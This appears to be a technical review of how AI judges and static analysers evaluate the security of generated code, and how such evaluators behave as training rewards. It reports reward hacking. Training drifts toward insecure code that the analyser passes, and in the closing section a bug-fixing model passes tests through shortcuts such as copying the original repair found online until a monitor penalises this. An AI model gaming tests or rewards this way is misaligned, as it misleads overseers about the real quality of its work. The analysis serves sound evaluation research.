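Experts can't read every program that a study produces, and an AI judge may be wrong too often to trust alone. Researchers therefore usually have experts label a sample, compare the judge's verdicts with those labels, and then let the judge label the rest. For example, *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of cryptographic code, used GPT-4o to judge about 2,250 answers from language models, and people checked 210 of them, with a kappa of 0.77. Trusting the other 2,040 or so verdicts means assuming that the judge did about as well on them.

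### From a sample to the rest

A careful version of the procedure goes like this:

1. Write one definition of "secure" and give it to both the experts and the judge.
2. Draw programs at random from those the judge will eventually label, and have experts label them without seeing its verdicts.
3. Divide the labelled programs into a tuning sample and a test sample. Keep all solutions to the same task on the same side.
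4. Adjust the judge's instructions on the tuning sample, then freeze both the instructions and the version of the judge.
5. Run the judge once on the test sample. Count misses and false alarms separately for each model that wrote code and each type of weakness.
6. Let the judge label the remaining programs, and report its error rates next to the results.

Without a separate test sample, the judge can look much better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 directories on a five-point scale. After it was tuned on 15 of them, it exactly matched the reference score for 80% of those 15, but for only 51.9% of all 54. These percentages correspond to 12 of the 15 tuning directories and 16 of the other 39 (41%).

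Wahi plausibly attributes the drop to overfitting, but the reference also changed. Senior engineers had scored only the 15 tuning directories. The scores for the other 39 came from a strong model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from overfitting and how much from the model's labels. Wahi acknowledges that the paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was no benchmark.

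The separate counts in step 5 matter because a judge can do well on average but badly in some cases. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write rules for static analysers, used an AI judge at three stages with two analysers. Three people checked 100 verdicts for each of the six combinations of stage and analyser. Overall, the judge matched the human majority on 556 of 600 items, with a kappa of 0.85. But when the majority answered "no", the judge answered "yes" 3% of the time in one combination and 19% in another.

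The type of weakness can matter as much. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), three security experts labelled 300 pieces of code that three automated tools had also checked. The experts and the tools agreed on 94% of the injection cases, 82% of the authentication cases and 78% of the path traversal cases, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder. If an AI judge's agreement with experts varied this much, its average error rate on a sample of mostly injection flaws would be misleading for a model whose mistakes mostly involve authentication.

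Estimating separate error rates for each model and weakness type takes many labels, though. Three models and four weakness types make 12 combinations, so even 50 labels for each would require 600 in total, and 50 labels give only a rough estimate of recall. A study whose main purpose is to compare models could pool the weakness types and use its labels to estimate separate error rates for each model.

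### A judge between two engineers

Lunghi and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.1, on the 50 programs that engineers A and B had labelled independently. The judge agreed with A on 37 programs (74%) and with B on 36 (72%), while the engineers agreed with each other on only 33 (66%). The judge matched both engineers on 28 of those 33. On the 17 where the engineers disagreed, it matched A nine times and B eight times.

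The paper doesn't print the full table of verdicts, but only one set of counts fits its agreement and kappa figures:

| | Judge: secure | Judge: insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both engineers: secure | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Both engineers: insecure | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| A: secure, B: insecure | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| A: insecure, B: secure | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 21 | 50 |

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the judge's labels fall within the range of disagreement between the two engineers. This supports only the claim that, on this sample, the judge differed from either engineer no more than the engineers differed from each other. That is a reasonable argument for using the judge, which can label thousands of programs, in a study that would otherwise have relied on one engineer.

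The judge agreed with each engineer more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that the judge is right. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, any answer agrees with one of them, so a judge that tossed a coin would also have split the 17 disputed programs roughly evenly. Only the 33 undisputed programs could count against the judge. It got five of those wrong, assuming the engineers are right where they agree, and could have got seven wrong and still passed this test. The test also becomes easier to pass as the engineers disagree more.

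The judge was lenient, despite the near-even 9-to-8 split. It called 11 of the 17 disputed programs secure. On the undisputed programs it made five errors, four of them by passing code that both engineers had labelled insecure. Overall it called 29 programs secure, compared with 30 for A and 17 for B. Its recall was 70% (14 of 20) and its false-alarm rate 23% against A's labels, compared with 61% (20 of 33) and 6% against B's.

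The sample is also small. Agreement on 28 of 33 programs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 93%.

### The ceiling set by the labels

Errors in the reference labels limit what any validation can show. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is always right scores only 90%, because it disagrees with those labels, while a judge that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

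In Lunghi and colleagues' sample, the two engineers' 100 labels contain at least 17 errors, so a perfect judge would agree with them at most 83% of the time, averaged over both engineers. GPT-5.1 averaged 73%. The ten-point difference comes from its five errors on programs the engineers agreed on, each of which counts twice because it conflicts with both engineers' labels.

A judge's true accuracy can also be lower than its score. If 10% of the labels are wrong and a judge disagrees with only 4% of all the labels, for a score of 96%, it must have repeated wrong labels on at least 6% of the programs. Its true accuracy is therefore at most 94%, and it would be 86% if the judge repeated all the experts' mistakes and was wrong on the 4% where it disagreed with them. A score above the ceiling suggests that the judge and the experts share blind spots.

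Experts and AI judges can agree more often when the question is narrower. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge only had to decide whether a reported finding matched a known vulnerability. Two PhD students in security labelled 50 findings separately and agreed on all of them, and the judge agreed with them on 48 (96%). The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake. Comparing a report with a known flaw is much easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code has a flaw, so the 96% agreement rate can't be assumed for judges that do the harder task.

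### Errors that cancel in the total

Some researchers use expert labels to train a judge as well as to test it. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on labelled programs to produce VC-Judge, which receives a program and the type of weakness to look for. The next table compares evaluators with human labels on the first of three test sets. The last column gives the share of programs each evaluator called secure minus the share people called secure.

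| | Agreement with people | Difference in secure share |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 63.4% | +34.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B, before the training | 57.4% | +16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | −13.0 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.4% | −13.4 points |
| VC-Judge | 78.2% | +1.4 points |

VC-Judge counted almost the right number of insecure programs, but it disagreed with people on more than one program in five. The percentages fit a sample of 216 programs, in which it would have passed 25 insecure programs and flagged 22 secure ones. These errors nearly cancel only because of this sample's mix of secure and insecure programs. If a better model wrote half as many insecure programs, VC-Judge would miss fewer of them but wrongly flag slightly more secure ones, so it would understate the improvement.

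The number 216 is also a reason for caution, because VC-Judge's training data included 216 AI-written programs from the same code-completion task, labelled by three master's students. If these are the programs in the test set, VC-Judge was trained on the answers. Its verdicts matched human labels for 74% and 78% of the programs in the other two test sets. A rule-based detector reached 73% on the first of those sets.

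The training labels have problems too. About 90% of the training examples came from BigVul, the dataset in which Zhang and Chen's agent overturned more than half of the "vulnerable" labels on which it could reach a decision.

The best way to instruct a judge is also unclear. When Wahi's judge had to explain its reasoning before giving a score, its matches with the 54 reference scores rose from 23 to 28. Four earlier rounds of changes to the rubric and checking instructions had brought no improvement. But when Mou and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo for an analysis along with its verdict, agreement fell on all three test sets, so researchers have to try such changes on their own tuning sample.

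The difference between individual verdicts and totals also matters in red-teaming, where researchers send a language model hostile prompts and count how often it misbehaves. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts and responses fixed and changed only the evaluator. Garak, a popular open-source scanner, mostly uses rules that match text. A rule that looks for standard refusal phrases may miss a refusal in unusual words and record a successful attack. Erez and colleagues compared Garak's evaluators with an AI judge, Grok-4.1, in 25 categories of attack. The two gave different verdicts on more than 5% of the responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

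The abstract says that reported attack success can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the evaluator. This is an upper bound, calculated from how often Grok-4.1 disagreed with a second AI judge, GPT-5.2. When two judges disagree on 33% of the responses, their success rates differ by 33 points only if the same judge counts every disputed response as a success. The rates can be the same if the disagreements cancel out, as VC-Judge's nearly did.

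GPT-5.2 also supplied the reference labels in this study. Grok-4.1 matched those labels 89% of the time, and Garak's own evaluators matched them 72% of the time. To check GPT-5.2, the first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with it on 186, or 93%. If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of all the labels, Grok-4.1's true accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 96%. Grok-4.1 would still be more accurate than Garak's evaluators, but the 200 labels come from one person, and nobody measured how often a second person would have disagreed.

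### Correcting the judge's flag rate

The formula that corrected CodeQL's flag rate, (p − f) / (r − f), also corrects an AI judge's flag rate p, given the judge's recall r and false-alarm rate f from a test sample. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, along with a confidence interval.

The correction works well only if the evaluator is fairly good. For CodeQL, r − f was only about 0.23, and dividing by that multiplies any error in the flag rate by more than four. If CodeQL had flagged 22% of the programs instead of 20%, the corrected rate would have been about 48% instead of 39%. For a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the same two-point increase in the flag rate would raise the corrected rate by only 2.5 points.

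Recall and the false-alarm rate are estimates from a limited number of labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure becomes unstable when the two rates are close. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing, meaning its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate.

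Even then the correction can fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents handling multi-step transactions. In one dataset it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the correction formula can't be positive, so the corrected defect rate is zero or less regardless of the true rate.

The corrected rate also depends on which engineer's labels we treat as right. GPT-5.1 called 45.5% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working RiskyPy programs insecure. Correcting this with GPT-5.1's error rates against engineer A's labels gives 47.5%, while using engineer B's labels gives 72.4%. Both figures are rough because the error rates come from only 50 programs, drawn from the whole experiment, but most of the gap reflects the engineers' different standards.

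A study that reuses a judge's error rates for a new model has to assume the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new model's code. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this the judge-invariance assumption. *CIPHER* makes a similar assumption when it argues that the remaining judge errors mainly affect absolute rates, so comparisons between models remain sound.

In an invented example, two models each write insecure code 40% of the time. The first tends to choose obsolete ciphers, and the judge catches 80% of its insecure programs. The second handles keys badly in subtle ways, and the judge catches 60%. The judge also wrongly flags 10% of each model's secure programs. In total it flags 38% of the first model's programs and 30% of the second's, so the second looks safer. Correcting both results with the judge's error rates on the first model changes these figures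 to 40% and 29%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 11.

Researchers often lack the labels to test whether a judge's error rates on one kind of data hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers measured its error rates on pairs that included AI reviews, then applied the same rates to pairs of human reviews. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption". Their treatment of uncertainty is still worth copying. Comments on the same paper are related, so they repeatedly resampled whole papers and varied the judge's error rates at the same time to see how much the result changed. A study of AI-written code could resample whole tasks for the same reason.

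### Combining a few expert labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids reusing error rates from another model. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), the method dates from 2023, and researchers now often use it to evaluate AI systems. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's result on a large set of programs and corrects it by the judge's average error on a small expert-labelled sample of those programs.

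Suppose a judge flags 30% of 5,000 programs from a new model. Experts label another 200 programs, drawn at random from the same source, and find 70 insecure (35%). The judge flags 56 of the 200 (28%), of which 48 are insecure and 8 are secure. The judge's rate on the labelled programs is seven percentage points below the experts' rate, so we add seven points to the 30% and estimate that 37% of the new model's programs are insecure.

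The 200 expert labels alone would have given an estimate of 35%, with a margin of error of about 6.6 points. Adding the judge's 5,000 verdicts reduces the margin to about 5.4 points, as if the experts had labelled nearly 300 programs. The margin shrinks because the judge agreed with the experts on 85% of the sample. The judge's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the expert sample measures their net effect.

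A weaker judge can make the estimate worse than the expert labels alone. GPT-5.1's verdicts on Lunghi and colleagues' programs disagreed with A's labels 26% of the time. At that rate, the simple method would be slightly less precise than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = expert rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

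Setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence, and λ = 1 gives the simple method. For GPT-5.1 and engineer A, the best weight would be a little under one half. Two hundred expert labels would then be as informative as about 255, even with an unlimited supply of machine labels. This helps, but it saves fewer expert labels than people hope for when they replace experts with a judge.

Researchers can also rely on a weak judge selectively. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose between two chatbot answers in each of about 55,000 comparisons and agreed with people on only 68% of them. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the comparisons where GPT-5.2 and people would probably agree, and used it to filter GPT-5.2's labels.

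Prediction-powered inference still needs experts to label a random sample of each new model's programs. The experts' errors also carry over into its estimate. If B labelled the sample, the method would estimate the share of programs that B would call insecure, with a narrower margin of error.

### Judges and generators from the same family

A judge may be especially poor at finding flaws in code from a related model. A model has some chance of avoiding the flaws it can detect, so the flaws left in its code are disproportionately ones it can't detect. A judge from the same family may miss them too, because models in a family often share training data and methods. For example, a model that treats any address starting with `https://example.com` as a safe redirect could both write the faulty redirect function and approve it.

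This could distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models both write insecure code 30% of the time, and the judge's false-alarm rate is 10% for both. If the judge's recall is 60% on code from the model in its own family and 85% on code from the other, it will flag 25% of the related model's programs and 32.5% of the other's. The related model will appear safer by 7.5 percentage points.

Mou and colleagues tested how well 20 models detect insecure code. GPT-4o flagged 99.6% of the insecure programs in a set written by Codex, an older OpenAI model, but only 63.1% of the insecure programs in its own output. Recall was lower on a model's own code for 16 of the 20 models. It was higher for the other four, including Llama 3 8B, which had a recall of 77% on the Codex set and 92% on its own code.

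These results are consistent with shared blind spots, but they have other possible explanations. A model's own programs may contain subtler flaws than Codex's, flaws that a judge from another family would also miss. The labels also came from different sources, an earlier study for the Codex programs and apparently VC-Judge for the newer ones. VC-Judge is a retrained version of Llama 3 8B, so Llama 3 8B's high score on its own code may partly reflect agreement between two related models. A cleaner test would have judges from two families grade the same programs from both families, using expert labels as the reference. If each judge missed more flaws in its own family's code than the other judge did, shared blind spots would be the likely explanation.

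Direct tests don't always find that a judge is more lenient toward code from its own model family. DualGauge reports that its judge wrongly accepted insecure code from its own family less often than code from others. Models may also share a failure because they don't check for a flaw, even when they can recognize it. GPT-4o approved the faulty redirect at first, but found the problem once Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned open redirects. Telling the judge which weakness to look for may therefore remove some shared errors, though it won't help with weaknesses that nobody thought to name.

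An AI judge can also be from the same family as a model that gave advice on the code. No OpenAI model wrote code in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, but one of their methods, Steering, gave models security recommendations from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.1 then judged the programs. If both GPT models share a mistaken idea of a safe repair, Steering would get credit for it. Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working, secure programs on RiskyPy by 11.9 points. Self-Refine, in which DeepSeek criticised its own code without advice from an OpenAI model, raised it by 11.0 points, so there is no sign of a large bonus for Steering. Expert labels on a sample of programs from each method would be a better check.

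Using several judges has limited benefit. *CIPHER* ran GPT-4o several times on each answer and took a majority vote, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes that GPT-4o makes every time. Judges from different companies are more independent, though they may have been trained on the same public code and bad security advice. When Erez and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1, the majority matched the reference labels 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 did alone.

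## Using a security evaluator as a training reward

A security evaluator that misses a flaw in a finished program makes a study slightly less accurate, but if developers train a model on the evaluator's verdicts, the same mistake can teach the model to write the flaw again.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs and a score determines which kinds of program it will write more often. That score is the reward signal. One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), goes like this:

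1. The model writes several programs for one task, often eight or ten.
2. An evaluator gives each program a reward, for example 1 if it passes the program as secure and 0 if it flags it.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model to make the above-average programs more likely and the below-average ones less likely.
5. It repeats this with other tasks, usually returning to each task many times.

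The algorithm has no other information about security. If the evaluator passes an insecure program, the algorithm makes similar programs more likely, just as it would if the program were secure. If all eight programs get the same verdict, security does not affect that step.

Two simpler methods depend on the evaluator in the same way. Developers can have a model write many programs, discard the ones the evaluator flags, and train the model on the rest. Or they can leave the model as it is and have it revise each program until the evaluator raises no more alerts.

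### Errors that stay fixed

Suppose first that an evaluator makes its mistakes at random, at rates that never change. A secure program earns 1 unless there is a false alarm, so its average reward is 1 − f, where f is the false-alarm rate. An insecure program earns 1 only if the evaluator misses the flaw, so its average reward is 1 − r, where r is recall. The gap between them is

(1 − f) − (1 − r) = r − f

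In the table rebuilt from Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, CodeQL's recall is about 0.34 and its false-alarm rate about 0.11. Secure programs would therefore receive an average reward of 0.89 and insecure ones 0.66, a gap of about 0.23, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluator. If we paired each insecure program with a secure one, the secure program would get the higher reward in about 31 of 100 pairs and the insecure one in about 7. The other 62 would tie.

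Semgrep's gap on the same programs is also about 0.23, because it catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. On other code, the gap can vanish. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran Semgrep on C and C++ code from before and after security fixes. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones, so a reward based on these results would slightly favour the vulnerable versions. One rule about `memset`, a standard function for filling memory, produced 63% of the findings and flagged vulnerable and fixed code about equally often. A model trained with this reward might learn mainly to avoid `memset`.

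With random errors, even a small positive gap is useful. If b is the share of programs that are insecure, the average reward is

1 − f − (r − f) × b

This is highest when b is zero, so the reward favours secure code as long as recall exceeds the false-alarm rate. A weak evaluator only makes training slower, because the algorithm needs more programs to average out the mistakes.

The rest of the reward can also offset the gap. Suppose unit tests and CodeQL each contribute half of the reward. Making a program secure then raises its average reward by about 0.12, while failing an additional quarter of the unit tests lowers it by 0.125. A security repair that breaks that many tests therefore wouldn't raise the average reward.

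Real analysers don't err at random, though. CodeQL gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same program. Filtering GPT-4o's 1,080 programs with CodeQL lowers the insecure share only from 39% to about 32%. Running it again removes none of the 276 insecure programs that passed, and each one earns the full reward. Requiring the programs to pass Semgrep too would leave about 598, of which 29% are insecure.

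### Why optimisation makes it worse

A filter only selects among existing programs. Training changes what the model writes, which can move it towards code that the evaluator wrongly passes.

Take the function that redirects visitors after login, and an analyser that flags it only if it has no address check at all. In this invented example, a model starts with three ways of writing the function:

| | Analyser | Before training | After training |
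|---|---|---|---|
| No check (insecure) | Flags it | 50% | 0% |
| Checks how the address begins (insecure) | Passes it | 30% | 60% |
| Compares the host name (secure) | Passes it | 20% | 40% |

Training eliminates the first version. The other two earn the same reward, so we can assume they stay in the same proportion. The average reward doubles from 0.5 to 1, but the share of insecure programs falls only from 80% to 60%. The analyser's recall drops from 63% to zero, even though the analyser itself hasn't changed. Anyone who corrected its final flag rate with the old recall would estimate that none of the programs are insecure.

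If the analyser also sometimes flagged the host-name comparison, the result would be worse, because the check on how the address begins would earn the highest reward. The model might then write only that check. All its redirects would be insecure, a larger share than before training, and all would pass the analyser.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. In machine learning, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a version of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. They could track both scores because they had the large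 model's score for every output. Security researchers have no complete reference like this, so they use tests that they hide from the system during optimisation.

### Five rounds of repair

Le and colleagues compared four kinds of security feedback using CWEval's own tests, which stayed hidden throughout. GPT-5.4-mini wrote solutions to the 119 CWEval tasks and revised them over five rounds using one kind of feedback. The feedback came from CodeQL, from an AI judge that read the source code, from tests that a model wrote along with their expected outputs, or from FALCON, which attacks the program and judges a record of what happened.

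| Feedback | Gain on its own measure | Gain on hidden tests | Change in programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points | +30 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points | +8 |
| AI judge | 16.0 points | none | 0 |
| Attacker-written tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points | −2 |

The last column gives the gains on the hidden tests as a number of programs. By the AI judge's own measure, its feedback brought three times as much progress as CodeQL's, but only CodeQL's feedback improved the code.

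The AI judge's net change of zero combines a gain in Python with losses in C++ and Go. The number of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 16 to 22 in Python, but fell from 14 to 10 in C++ and from 8 to 6 in Go. The feedback therefore did change the code, and someone who tested only Python would have concluded that it worked well.

FALCON and the attacker-written tests make a useful comparison because GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks for both. It only had to supply hostile input for FALCON, but for the attacker-written tests it also had to state the correct output. If it got that output wrong, a correct program would fail and the coding model would change it unnecessarily.

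The two measures aren't quite equivalent, because the hidden tests count a program only if it both works and is secure. Some of the AI judge's 16 points may have come from changes that really improved security but broke the program. Such a repair isn't much use, but it is a different failure from leaving the flaw in place.

Le and colleagues both designed FALCON and ran this comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable. The choice of hidden tests may also favour FALCON. CWEval's tests and FALCON both run the code and check for harmful effects, so they may miss some of the same flaws. According to the paper, nobody consulted the hidden tests when writing FALCON's detectors, which rules out direct copying but not this similarity.

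The benefit was smaller on larger projects. On SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 changes to existing Python projects, FALCON's feedback raised the share of tasks that passed the security criteria by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. Its functional pass rate also rose slightly, so the security gain didn't come from breaking the projects.

### Training two small models

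Le and colleagues also used FALCON as a reward to train the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 655 tasks. Half of the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and the other half came from a security evaluator. They compared FALCON with REAL, which uses static analysis, and SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code security. The next table gives the percentage of programs that both worked and were secure on 164 other tasks, according to tests that no reward used.

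| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0 | 77.3 |

The training reward rose in all six set-ups. But when the 3B model trained on REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its score on the hidden tests eventually fell while the reward kept rising, as in the 2023 experiment.

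Averaging REAL and SecCodePRM didn't help, perhaps because both rewards depend on how the code looks and share some mistakes. Adding either one to FALCON helped. SecCodePRM gave the worst result alone at both model sizes, but the best 7B model used it together with FALCON, so an evaluator that is too weak to use alone can still be useful in combination.

FALCON works differently as a reward than when it guides repairs. The AI judge takes no part, and a program gets 0 only if a fixed detector or the crash check finds a violation. Every other program gets 1, even if no attack reached the code. Le and colleagues accept missing more flaws in order to avoid false alarms, which would repeatedly penalise correct code and could push the model towards overcautious programs that don't work.

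The attacks also stayed the same throughout training. To save money, a small model wrote one set per task beforehand, based on the untrained model's solutions. The model being trained wrote 8 programs per task in each of 50 passes through the data, so it had about 400 attempts at each task against the same attacks. It could have learned to block only those inputs. The gains on new tasks show that it learned something more general, but new attacks during training might have taught it more. Le and colleagues list the fixed set of attacks as a limitation.

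### Analyser alerts during generation

Lunghi and colleagues studied ways to guide a model by showing it analyser alerts while it writes or revises a program. They didn't train the model on these alerts, so a bad alert can spoil one program but has no lasting effect on how the model writes code.

They tested four ways of using the alerts. In Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Comment is similar but puts the alert in a code comment. The other two are versions of FDSP, which repairs finished programs. One uses Bandit's alerts and the other uses Semgrep's. The next table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy. It includes Self-Refine, which uses no analyser, for comparison. Both columns count only working programs.

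| Method | Gain in programs without alerts | Gain in programs the AI judge called secure |
|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Semgrep | +48.4 points | +9.1 points |
| Steering | +47.0 points | +11.9 points |
| FDSP with Bandit | +43.8 points | +13.7 points |
| Comment | +12.3 points | −6.8 points |
| Self-Refine | +16.4 points | +11.0 points |

Self-Refine improved confirmed security about as much as Steering did, but it would look only a third as good if judged by alert counts. Alert counts are especially misleading for methods that respond to alerts.

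Alerts fell significantly in all 12 comparisons (four methods, each tested with three models), but the AI judge confirmed a security gain in only two, both with DeepSeek. The judge's errors may explain some of this difference. Its recall was only about 50 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, so a real improvement of 20 points would appear as roughly 10 and might not reach significance. But these errors can't be the whole explanation, because the share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the other ten comparisons.

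Many of those losses came from broken programs. When Semgrep guided FDSP on the smaller Qwen model, the share of programs with alerts fell from 74% to 1.4%, but 52% of all the programs now had no alert and didn't work.

Lunghi and colleagues also followed individual alerts in Steering. On RiskyPy and the two other benchmarks, Semgrep flagged `eval`, which runs text as code, in 33 of DeepSeek's programs. DeepSeek fixed 21 without breaking any, and in another 6 the alert disappeared but the program was still insecure. The larger Qwen model fixed only 2 of 63 and broke 23. Replacing `eval` usually means restructuring the code around it, which Qwen often couldn't do. So an alert that helps one model may make another model's code worse.

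Mistaken alerts could do more damage in training. Semgrep flags a network setting that BaxBench requires, and the models followed that alert in 79 of 83 cases. If the alert also lowered a training reward, training would push the model away from that setting on every server task. Functional tests could counteract this, but only if they connect to the server from outside, because a server that accepts only local connections still works when tested from its own machine.

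### A security score for code that doesn't run

A reward can be poor because of the tasks as well as the evaluator. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small model with a reward that was 60% functionality and 40% a security score from Bandit. The functional part gave partial credit: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing something, and more for each test passed. This helps early in training, when almost every program fails every test and would otherwise get no credit.

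Sijwali and Saha trained and tested their models on programming puzzles, which rarely involve databases, passwords or web requests. In a pilot with 20 puzzles per model, Bandit raised no alerts on programs from any version of the model. The security score was therefore always 1 and added the same 0.4 to every reward. They acknowledge that it did not help distinguish the models.

The perfect score also included programs that couldn't run. One version of the model produced valid Python in only 15% of its outputs, yet 100% were "clean". Bandit has to parse a file before it can search for flaws, so a file with a syntax error generally produces no alerts. In an earlier benchmark of untrained models, StarCoder2 had the cleanest code, with 99.7% free of alerts, but only 1.3% of its programs passed all their tests. Sijwali and Saha present their results as a pilot and plan a larger evaluation with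 more security checks.

### A reward model trained on old vulnerabilities

In February 2026, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyser with a trained model. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, and taught it to recognise vulnerabilities in several steps:

1. They took labelled code from PrimeVul and CrossVul, whose labels come from commits that fixed security flaws.
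2. They gave each program and its label to GPT-4.1, which wrote an explanation of the verdict.
3. They trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the explanations and verdicts.
4. They trained it further on a third dataset, R2Vul, and rewarded it when its verdict matched the label.

Experts didn't label this code for this purpose, so the reward depends on old commit records and on GPT-4.1. PrimeVul is a fairly good choice, since Zhang and Chen's agent confirmed 92% of its "vulnerable" labels. But GPT-4.1 was given the label before it wrote each explanation. If the label was wrong, GPT-4.1 may have written a plausible argument for the mistake, and Qwen3-8B would have learned from it.

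Averaged over four test sets, the finished reward model had a recall of 81% and a precision of 59%, and its combined score was better than GPT-4.1's. Its results varied a lot between test sets. On PrimeVul, its recall was also 81%, but its precision was only 50.3%. If half of those test functions are vulnerable, as in a test made of before-and-after pairs, the false-alarm rate was about 80% and the reward gap was about 0.01. The same calculation for R2Vul gives a gap of 0.44. PrimeVul contains C and C++ functions without the code around them, so the reward model may do better on complete programs.

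Wu and colleagues didn't have unit tests for their 24,000 training tasks. To discourage the model from deleting code, they compared each new program with the one the untrained model had written for the same task. Let v be 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Let l be 1 if the new program has a similar length, and as low as −2 if it is much shorter or longer. Let s, from 0 to 1, measure how similar the two programs' structures are. With one point for correct formatting, the reward is

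1 + v + l + v × l × (1 + s)

A program of similar length with s = 0.8 earns 7.6 if it passes and 2 if the reward model flags it. A nearly empty program that passes earns −3, so deleting nearly all the code earns less than leaving the flaw in.

The similarity term is a sensible way to discourage empty programs, but similarity is a rough measure of whether a program works. A program can have the same structure as the original and still fail because of one wrong comparison, and a good repair may need a different structure. When Wu and colleagues removed the similarity term, functionality fell by 5.6 points, but security rose by 2.0.

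They tested the trained models on CyberSecEval, which looks for insecure patterns in the code, and on CWEval, which runs attacks. The table gives a combined score in which a program counts only if it is secure, and counts less if it only partly works.

| | CyberSecEval | CWEval |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0 → 25.8 | 19.0 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5 → 29.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0 → 37.3 | 32.9 → 34.3 |

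The average gain was 4.4 points on CyberSecEval but only 1.5 on CWEval. CWEval has 119 tasks, so 1.5 points is about two programs. The improvement of approximately 10% reported in the abstract is relative to the starting score. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average rose from 32.5 to 35.8.

Removing the security term from the reward lowered the security rate by 6 points. Naming the weakness to look for in each task also improved the reward model's accuracy. However, a program that avoids SQL injection but leaks a password could still earn the full reward on an SQL injection task.

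### Whether any fixed reward can last

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no fixed reward stays adequate as a model improves. According to the paper, a reward should be cheap enough to use in training, reflect what people want, and remain reliable when a model is optimised against it. The paper argues that unit tests cover too little of what people want, AI judges can be exploited, and expert review is too expensive to scale.

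The paper's clearest evidence comes from training a model to fix ordinary bugs, not security flaws. The Qwen Team rewarded the model when its repairs passed the tests, but some passing attempts had used shortcuts, such as finding the original repair online. The team then added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt for suspicious behaviour and reduced the reward when it found any. An AI reviewer repeatedly searched new attempts for shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

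| Average on three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the first two. The model trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on the tests, although far fewer of its solutions were legitimate.

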